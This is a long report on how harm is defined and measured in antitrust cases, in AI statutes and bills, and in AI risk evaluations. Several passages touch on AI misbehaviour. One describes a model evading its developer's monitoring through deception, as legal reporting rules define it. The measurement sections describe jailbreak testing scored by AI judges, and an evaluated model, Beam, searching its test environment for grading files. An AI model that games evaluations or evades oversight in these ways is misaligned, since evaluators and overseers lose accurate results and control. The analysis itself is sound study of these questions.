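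The case concerned books expected to sell well, for which publishers paid advances of at least $250,000. Penguin Random House had about 37 per cent of that market and Simon & Schuster about 12 per cent. A merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so this one would have raised it by nearly 890 points, far above the level at which courts already presumed harm. Agents could also testify about auctions in which the two publishers had bid against each other. Pan could therefore assess harm to authors, as sellers, with the same tools that judges use to assess harm to buyers.

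The athletes in *Alston* were also sellers. They sold their labour, and the natural comparison was what they would have earned if the universities had competed for it. The Supreme Court could use the existing definition of harm once it recognised that buyers who agree to pay less can do the same kind of damage as sellers who agree to charge more.

The FTC failed to establish a labour claim when it challenged Kroger's attempt to buy Albertsons. It argued that the merger would weaken unions' bargaining power. If workers at one chain went on strike, shoppers could go to the other, which put pressure on the first chain to settle. A merger would remove that pressure. The theory is plausible, but the FTC proposed a labour market made up only of unionised grocery jobs. In December 2024 a federal judge in Oregon blocked the merger to protect shoppers, but found too little evidence to support that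 market definition.

Facebook users have made an even less familiar claim. They say Facebook used its monopoly to take their personal data without paying for it, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026). Like the authors, they present themselves as underpaid sellers. But publishers keep records of competing bids for books, and social networks have never regularly bid for ordinary users' data. Without a going rate, it is hard to tell how much the users lost, or whether a network facing more competition would have paid them anything.

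Courts have therefore accepted new kinds of victims more easily than new kinds of harm. It helped the authors and athletes that underpaying sellers is the same kind of harm as overcharging buyers.

### What Google and Meta had to answer for

The Justice Department won its case about Google's search engine without proving that users paid more for searches, which are free. Google had paid Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine on their products, spending more than $26 billion in 2021. The GW Competition & Innovation Lab stresses that officials from both parties challenged the contracts Google used to keep rivals away from users, rather than its spending on research.

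In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the contracts were illegal. Google handled almost 90 per cent of American searches, and the contracts covered about half of them. Rivals couldn't get enough users to improve their results, and had less reason to invest. Mehta also found that Google could raise the price of text advertisements without worrying about competitors. He relied on the 2001 *Microsoft* decision, which meant the government did not have to show exactly how the market would have developed without the contracts.

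That uncertainty mattered again when Mehta chose a remedy. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He thought the evidence connecting Google's conduct to its dominance was too weak for such a drastic order, and that AI chatbots were already changing the market. Both sides appealed.

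The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025. It had accused the company of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate competitors, and wanted to undo the purchases. Its case depended on defining the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps people use to keep up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg decided that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube, and that it had no monopoly once the market included them.

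None of these services charged users, so judges needed a way other than price to tell which were substitutes. Boasberg looked at events such as outages. When Meta's apps went down, people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, and when TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States in January 2025, they turned to Meta's apps. The apps had also become more alike. Meta says that friends' posts now make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's main feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

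Timing mattered as much as market definition. Meta bought Instagram in 2012, when TikTok did not exist. But the part of the FTC Act that the agency sued under allows an injunction only against someone who is breaking the law or about to break it. Boasberg therefore required the FTC to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was still asking an appeals court to revive the case. Business groups oppose the appeal and dispute the FTC's reading of the law that allows it to sue, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

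### Antitrust in late 2026

Support for going beyond consumer prices no longer divides neatly along party lines. Ferguson, a Republican, has cited Theodore Roosevelt's 1912 call for good wages and fair treatment of farmers and business rivals, as well as reasonable prices. In September 2026 another Republican commissioner, Mark Meador, accused Khan of putting her own ambitions before the FTC's mission. But he also wants the agency to use Section 5 more, according to *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan* (Keith, 2026). Meador complained that past leaders preferred cases they could easily win and so never worked out what the law prohibits. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Parsing The Latest Signals On FTC Section 5 Enforcement* expect continued attention to technology and labour markets.

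In June 2026, the Supreme Court ended the FTC's independence from the president. Its decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* struck down the law that had stopped presidents from firing commissioners without good cause. The American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) records a conference about the consequences. Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who lost the case, argued that protection from dismissal had encouraged compromise and made policies last longer. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair, credited the agency's customs for this instead. She also criticised its "on-again, off-again, on-again" statements about Section 5 and wanted Congress to write clearer laws. A broad standard that exists only in a policy statement can now change faster.

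States are also becoming more active. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* reports that state attorneys general challenged two large media mergers on their own in that period, while federal officials settled others. By October the states had settled one of those cases, over Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*. Barnett describes a California proposal that would name "fair competition" as a goal and sometimes let plaintiffs sue a dominant company without defining a market. If it becomes law, courts would apply a broader standard that a legislature chose.

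### The standard, the facts, the judges or the agency's powers?

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard see the record as a victory. Takigawa and Radic (2026), in *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again*, say the standard's critics have changed political rhetoric much more than the law. They think rivalry with China has strengthened the standard further, because governments now care more about innovation and efficiency. Barnett adds that America's technology companies have flourished under it while Europe, with stricter rules, has fallen behind. But Europe also differs in its capital markets, languages and labour laws, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of antitrust. A government's wish for strong AI companies is also not evidence of whether a particular contract hurt anybody.

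The defeats had different causes. The non-compete rule failed mainly because the FTC's powers were limited. The FTC lost to Meta mostly on the facts, because people had come to use TikTok and Instagram in similar ways, and partly because of the law it sued under. A protection-of-competition standard would probably not have changed that result, because the standard's supporters still want plaintiffs to define markets and prove market power. Which judge heard a case also mattered, as the disagreement over the non-compete rule shows, but the same courts that ruled for Meta and AT&T also ruled against Google and Penguin Random House.

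The Constitution also limits how far an agency can go, because Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to a commission without a principle to guide it. Werden (2023), in *Unfair Methods of Competition under Section 5*, notes that legislators in 1914 believed their ban on unfair methods of competition supplied that principle. The principle becomes harder to identify as an agency reads more goals into the ban.

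Glick and colleagues conclude that the choice of standard has only a marginal effect on rule-of-reason cases. They rely on Carrier's survey, in which nearly every case ended at the first step, where evidence about prices isn't essential. The standards differ more at the second step. When the games company Epic sued Apple, for example, an appeals court accepted the protection of intellectual property as one of Apple's reasons for excluding a rival app store. Glick and colleagues say a protection-of-competition standard would not allow that defence, because a patent or copyright limits competition.

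Their conclusion fits the cases here, but Carrier's figures support it less than they seem to. The first step is where a different standard would help a plaintiff who can prove damage to rivalry but not to buyers. Some of the plaintiffs who lost at that step failed to prove market power, which both standards require, but the survey doesn't show how many of the others would have won under a different standard. It also leaves out companies that never sued because they couldn't prove that prices would have fallen, so the standard could matter a great deal even if it didn't change the result of any case that reaches a judge.

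## How do AI laws and bills define harm today?

Recent state laws on frontier models define harm much more specifically than the antitrust statutes, which left judges to work out what counted as harm. The state laws even set how many people must be injured for a disaster to count as catastrophic. Most of them copy California's SB 53, so quirks in its wording now matter well beyond California.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

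SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main term is "catastrophic risk". According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial online copy, this means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain kind. The disaster has to meet three conditions:

- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
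- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, while exactly 50 deaths would not.

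Summaries differ on the third condition. Under the statute, the harm must arise from an incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", so one of the listed behaviours must lead to the harm. A model that escaped its developer's control but could do nothing worse than delete a few files would not pose a catastrophic risk. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, instead lists the behaviours next to the deaths and property damage, as if a model that evaded control were a catastrophic risk whatever happened next.

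These pathways exclude some very serious harms. Suppose an AI model runs a city's trains on its own and makes a mistake that kills 80 people. The model hasn't helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, so the crash counts only if a person who did the same thing would have committed one of the listed crimes. A fatal mistake usually amounts to manslaughter at most, and manslaughter isn't on the list. Or suppose a hacker directs a model, step by step, in a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. Because a human was directing the model, the attack probably falls outside the definition too.

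SB 53 also doesn't require developers to count the risk from information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Lost share value is not property damage, so if a cyberattack cut a company's market value by $5 billion, none of that would count towards the $1 billion threshold. If an AI system stole $1.2 billion from the company's customers, the theft probably would count, because the law covers intangible property.

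Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" is defined by a number. Each large developer describes in its safety framework the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so companies largely decide for themselves how likely a disaster must be to count.

SB 53's definition of harm determines what developers must plan for, report and tell the truth about, but the law does not prohibit causing a catastrophe. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, even if nobody gets hurt. It could also follow its framework exactly, contribute to hundreds of deaths, and still not violate SB 53, though it might be liable under other laws. Harm therefore plays a much weaker role in SB 53 than in antitrust's rule of reason.

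A second term, "critical safety incident", determines what developers must report to the state within 15 days. The harm usually has to have happened already, but one injured person can be enough. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The developer must report that without waiting for an injury, provided the episode shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

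### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature first passed a quite different version of the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum reported, before the governor acted on the bill, that it would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That would have been a full harm standard, since the risk of harm would have made the release unlawful. But the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, and those actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it.

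Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text that was nearly verbatim SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two laws now define catastrophic risk identically. The change broadened the definition of harm to cover risks such as a one-in-200 chance of disaster, which might well be foreseeable and material even though the disaster is not a probable consequence. It also weakened the law, because New York gave up the ban in return.

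Some differences remain in how quickly developers must report. New York allows 72 hours for most critical safety incidents. But developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California has the same 24-hour rule. Hochul signed the last amendments in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

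Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definition matches California's almost word for word, including the exclusion of share value. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definitions in all three states virtually identical. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although many Illinois duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

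Copying makes compliance easier because a developer can assess a model once for all three states. It also leaves the train crash and the human-directed cyberattack outside all three laws.

### Small changes in a federal bill

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill that followed in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Both versions use California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the wording around those figures differs in ways that could change how cases are decided.

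The June draft left out the phrase "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act put it back. If AI agents working without supervision stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, and the June draft would have covered the risk of such a fraud. SB 53 would cover it only if a court treated a year of separate thefts as one incident.

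On one reading, the draft was stricter about causation. It required the harm to occur "as a result of" the model's behaviour, which a court could take to mean that the harm would not have happened otherwise. The FRONTIER Act returned to California's "materially contribute". If terrorists got useful advice from a model but might have managed without it, a victim would have a stronger case under the FRONTIER Act's wording.

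The draft's definitions also did not exclude lost share value. A large technology company can lose $1 billion of market value in a morning of ordinary trading, so even a modest cyberattack might have qualified as catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act excludes such losses.

The FRONTIER Act also makes two changes on weapons. It adds cyber weapons to the list, so helping a hacker build one can count even when the hacker stays in charge. It also covers assistance that is "not publicly available", whereas the states require "expert-level" assistance. The new wording could matter if a rival company released a free model that gave the same dangerous help. In the states, information from another foundation model doesn't count as public. The FRONTIER Act repeats that exclusion, but not in its weapons clause, so a developer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available. If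 courts agreed, the law would cover less of this help as dangerous models became more widely available.

The FRONTIER Act would also change incident reports by requiring developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Federal officials would learn about the theft of a dangerous model in time to warn people, while California would learn about it only after somebody had died or been injured.

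The bill also goes further than the states by defining how much risk is acceptable. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. This test resembles Williamson's weighing of cost savings against market power, which American courts have avoided even for mergers, where estimates are much more reliable.

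The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is broader than it sounds because a catastrophic risk is only a possibility, so one could say that the risk is present today even if the disaster would be years away.

If Congress passed the bill, these definitions would largely replace the states' versions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause that overrides state law.

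### The European Union's broader terms

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines harm differently for different kinds of AI. For the most capable general-purpose models, it uses the term "systemic risk", which must come specifically from the model's high-impact capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition has no minimum number of victims and no list of required behaviours, so the train crash might count. Damage to elections, which the American definitions don't cover, might also count.

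In practice, the term "systemic risk" is less open-ended than it looks. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 names four systemic risks that developers should always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who follow the code must also look for other systemic risks. Three of the four named risks closely resemble SB 53's pathways.

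The Act bans manipulative AI that causes or is "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. The ban covers deceptive or subliminal techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a harmful choice they would not otherwise have made. A similar ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or poverty. As in antitrust, legality depends on harm, since the same technique is lawful under the ban if it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions damage to physical or mental health and to finances and, unlike a single-incident rule, recognises that harm can build up over time.

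Fundamental rights matter most for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system on the Act's list of sensitive uses can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, unless it profiles people. A breach of laws protecting fundamental rights can also be a "serious incident" even if nobody is injured. Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The bans on manipulation and the duties for models with systemic risk already apply.

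### Colorado's move from discrimination to adverse outcomes

Colorado's 2024 law was the best-known American attempt to make discrimination by AI a harm in its own right, but it will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that Alston & Bird (2026) describe as "doing away with the concept" of algorithmic discrimination. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

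The central term in the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is "adverse outcome", a decision that denies or materially reduces someone's access to a job, home, loan, school place, insurance, health care or essential public service, or offers terms bad enough to have much the same effect. The law applies if an automated system materially influenced the decision, which requires that its output affected the result and was more than a trivial factor.

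An adverse outcome gives a person the same rights whether or not it is unfair. Suppose a bank's software turns down one applicant who could never repay the loan, and another because of a postcode that happens to track race. The bank must explain the decision and the software's role in it to each applicant within 30 days. Both can also correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". Older civil rights laws determine whether the second applicant suffered discrimination, and both the bank and the software's developer can still be liable under them.

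This makes the law much easier to apply, since a rejection letter is enough to prove an adverse outcome. But it also makes patterns harder to find, because one rejected applicant usually cannot tell that applicants from the same neighbourhood are all being rejected. Along with the old duty of care, the state dropped a requirement for companies to assess their systems' impact, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the privacy group EPIC.

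### Four kinds of harm, and what each leaves out

| Law or bill | Kind of harm | Size | Probability | Causal link | Must harm have happened? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Death, serious injury, property loss | Over 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Developer's work materially contributes, through a listed behaviour | No, but usually yes for incident reports | California in force; New York and Illinois start 1 January 2027 |
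| June discussion draft | Same | Same figures, over any number of incidents | Same | Harm is "a result of" a listed behaviour | No, even for incident reports | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Same | Over 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Same | As in the states, with cyber weapons added | No, and often not for incident reports | Pending in the House |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Health, safety, security, rights, society | "Significant impact" on the EU market | "Reasonably foreseeable", if not already actual | Comes from the model's high-impact capabilities | No | In force |
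| EU AI Act: manipulation ban | Harm to a person or group | "Significant" | "Reasonably likely", if not already caused | Technique changes a person's decision | No | In force |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Health, safety, fundamental rights | "Significant" risk | No set level | System has a listed use | No | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Lost access to jobs, homes, loans and similar | "Material" | None | System materially influenced the decision | Yes, for explanations and appeals | Starts 1 January 2027 unless delayed |

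The American frontier laws cover mass physical harm and very large property losses. They leave out damage that builds up through many smaller events. For example, they would not cover the deaths of 60 teenagers who took their own lives over several years after talking to the same chatbot, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and encouraging suicide isn't one of the listed behaviours. They also leave out harms that are neither injuries nor property losses, such as a rigged election.

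The EU's ban on manipulative AI protects individuals, so the death of one teenager could be enough harm to trigger it. But the ban covers only harm caused by manipulation. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine by mistake and someone dies, the victim's family would have to rely on other laws.

Laws based on rights, like Colorado's and the EU's high-risk rules, can protect people who have lost an opportunity but have no medical injury. They mostly cover decisions about individuals in certain areas of life. Colorado's law, for example, excludes advertising, search and content moderation, although these can affect which jobs people hear about.

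Only the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly covers effects on society as a whole. But almost any large social change could qualify, and the Act doesn't specify how much change is too much. The definition also applies only to risks from the most capable models, so it doesn't cover the combined effect of thousands of ordinary systems.

American legislators have treated at least one social effect of AI, job losses, as something employers should disclose. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the June draft would have made employers give 60 days' notice when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, with an estimate of how many of the lost jobs were due to AI. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, but Connecticut now requires employers who file mass layoff notices to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI.

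## Which AI harms can be measured?

After a disaster, it is easy to check whether more than 50 people died or were seriously injured, a threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. But somebody has to estimate the risk beforehand, and most methods for doing this with AI are only a few years old. By comparison, economists needed decades to turn sales records into good estimates of how mergers affect prices. Measuring any harm takes a unit, such as deaths or dollars, and a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise, and people often agree on the unit but disagree about the baseline.

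### Harm compared with what?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family says a doctor would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that policy could have produced. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) treats this as a dispute about the baseline, because the two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed.

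Their solution is to state the baseline openly, as a default level of well-being. An action harms someone only if it causes an outcome worse than the default, and worse than an alternative action would have brought. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers turn this into an amount. Roughly,

harm = min(d, a) − u

where d is the default, a is how well off the best alternative would have left the person, and u is how well off the person actually is. If the result is negative, the harm is zero. In their example, a waiter can expect a $20 tip on a $100 bill. A customer who has only $5 in cash leaves $1, so the harm is $4. If the customer had $30 and left $20, the waiter suffered no harm, even though a bigger tip was possible.

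Whether a treatment counts as harmful can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a disease kills half of all untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others, so 20 per cent die. Compared with no treatment, it harms nobody. But a riskier treatment is also available, which cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the rest. If the two treatments work independently, 80 per cent of the patients who die on the mild one would have survived on the risky one. Beckers and colleagues therefore calculate that the mild treatment harms 16 per cent of all patients. A chatbot whose medical advice is better than nothing but worse than a doctor's raises the same problem.

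### Death, injury and property damage

Self-driving cars show how well AI harm can be measured. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. By June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody was 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58.

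These are the company's own figures, but others can check them. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, and the company lists the reports it used. Its researchers also described their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a traffic safety journal.

The human baseline is weaker because it comes from police reports. Federal officials estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects the human rate for this when it compares all injuries but not when it compares serious ones, so the true human rate of serious injuries may be higher than 0.21. Minor property damage is even harder to compare because Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while people often don't report a scraped bumper.

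Harm from cars can also be measured per mile driven. Most AI systems have no equally good measure of use. The public AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collect reports of harm, largely from the news. These reports help identify what goes wrong, but they can't show how often. If reports of dangerous chatbot advice double in a year when conversations triple, the rate of reported harm falls by a third, but the database shows only the doubling. Reports could also double because journalists became more interested.

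### Fraud

Losses from fraud can be measured in money, and a bank can usually say exactly how much a victim lost. In 2024, for example, the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfaked colleagues. National totals are less reliable because many victims are too embarrassed to report a fraud, and victims may not know whether the criminal used AI.

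Working out how much of the loss AI caused is harder. Suppose a bank's customers lose $100 million to fraud in one year and $130 million in the next, after voice cloning becomes cheap. Investigators find that cloned voices were used in cases accounting for $50 million of the second year's losses. Some of those victims would have believed an ordinary phone call, so voice cloning probably caused less than $50 million of the losses. The $30 million increase isn't the right figure either, because the bank may have improved its defences in the meantime.

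Merger studies can use unaffected areas as a comparison, but voice cloning became available nearly everywhere at about the same time.

### Discrimination

The simplest measure of discrimination compares how often two groups succeed. Suppose hiring software selects 30 per cent of female applicants and 50 per cent of male applicants. Dividing 30 by 50 gives a ratio of 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that American federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The baseline is the other group's success rate, so anyone with the full list of applicants and decisions can repeat the calculation.

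The ratio can mislead when samples are small. If the software selected 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance could easily explain the difference. The ratio can also hide a large gap in failure rates. If software clears 90 per cent of one group and 99 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.91, which is close to equal, although people in the first group are ten times as likely to fail.

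The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ. If 30 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men held a licence required for the job, software that selected exactly those people would also have a ratio of 0.6. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the job really needs the licence, and perhaps on why fewer women have one. So a company can measure a gap precisely without settling whether it is a harm. Outsiders often can't measure the gap without the company's records.

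### Psychological harm and manipulation

Psychologists have standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety and loneliness. Researchers could give a chatbot to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves' scores a few months later. This method works reasonably well for common, mild effects but badly for the most serious ones. Suppose 15 in every 100,000 people would normally die by suicide in a year, and a chatbot raised that to 18. A trial would need nearly three million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and no ethics board would approve it.

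Companies could study their existing users instead. But lonely people may turn to chatbots more often, so heavy use could be a symptom of distress as well as a cause. A researcher would need to know how users felt before they started, but the companies' chat records begin only when people start using the product.

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation with a model. A change in opinion alone doesn't show manipulation, because good arguments change minds too. If someone buys a more expensive insurance policy after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have manipulated them or given them sound advice. To count cases of manipulation, researchers first have to decide which kinds of influence are illegitimate.

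### Help with weapons and cyberattacks

To find out before an attack whether a model helps attackers, researchers give test tasks to people with and without the model and compare the results. They usually call the difference "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it suggests an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

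*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use the internet or a group that could also use leading models from mid-2025. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

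The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

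Computer-based tests have produced much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. It also recommends separate figures for different kinds of users, since a little help may let an expert do far more damage.

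Even the laboratory result has more than one explanation. The novices may have lacked practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the notebooks and chat records for one task. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the right ones, so most failures seemed to come from poor laboratory work. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

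Measurements of how much AI helps with cyberattacks have gone out of date even faster. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom had access to AI. Most differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI.

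That study appeared in May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reported that AI agents could solve each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with only simple instructions and a little supervision. The earlier trial was already a poor guide to what a novice could do, though it may have measured 2025 chatbots accurately. Neither study shows how many real attacks would succeed, because the challenges had no active defenders.

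### A moving baseline

Companies can also make a model look safer by choosing a different baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as help beyond what an attacker could get from other public research or tools, such as an internet search. Reflection AI compared its open model, Beam, with a rival open model, Kimi K3.

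Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous historical virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and there was no control group working without a model. Kimi K3's users averaged 6.6 points and Beam's averaged 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 accounted for most of the gap. Reflection AI said the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

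The many zeros give that conclusion some support, but the trial had no group working without a model, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped. If every company shows only that its new model is no more helpful to attackers than the most dangerous one already available, or only slightly more, each release can look harmless while the help available to attackers keeps growing. The FRONTIER Act's clause on assistance that is "not publicly available" could have a similar effect.

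### One model, scored at 40 per cent and zero

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and another AI model often marks the answers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes 225 automated attempts to get harmful material out of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. An AI judge counted 40 per cent of the attempts as successful. One of the researchers then read every response the judge had counted as successful and found no usable harmful instructions. The judge had often counted neatly organised refusals as cooperation.

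The true figure may not be exactly zero. Only one person checked the responses, and they kept no record of individual decisions. Three other automated graders, using a published scale for harmful content, gave figures between 1.9 and 11.6 per cent. In the same exercise with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, an AI judge gave a figure of 60.9 per cent and the human check gave 45.8 per cent. A regulator who relied on the AI judges would have exaggerated the danger from both models and understated the difference between them.

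### Loss of control and disasters that haven't happened

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026) reports that loss of control has no accepted measure. The paper reviews OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which would require companies to evaluate "severe risk" but does not define the term.

Companies can count worrying behaviour in tests, but they first have to decide which behaviour is worrying. During some of Reflection AI's biology tests, the model Beam searched its closed test environment for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers, but found nothing useful. One evaluator might record this as attempted cheating, while another might see a program checking which files were available. Neither would have an agreed way to compare this behaviour with that of a model that ignored an order to stop.

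A long record without failures still lets us put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about that level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if there are no failures, and about 47,000 if there is one.

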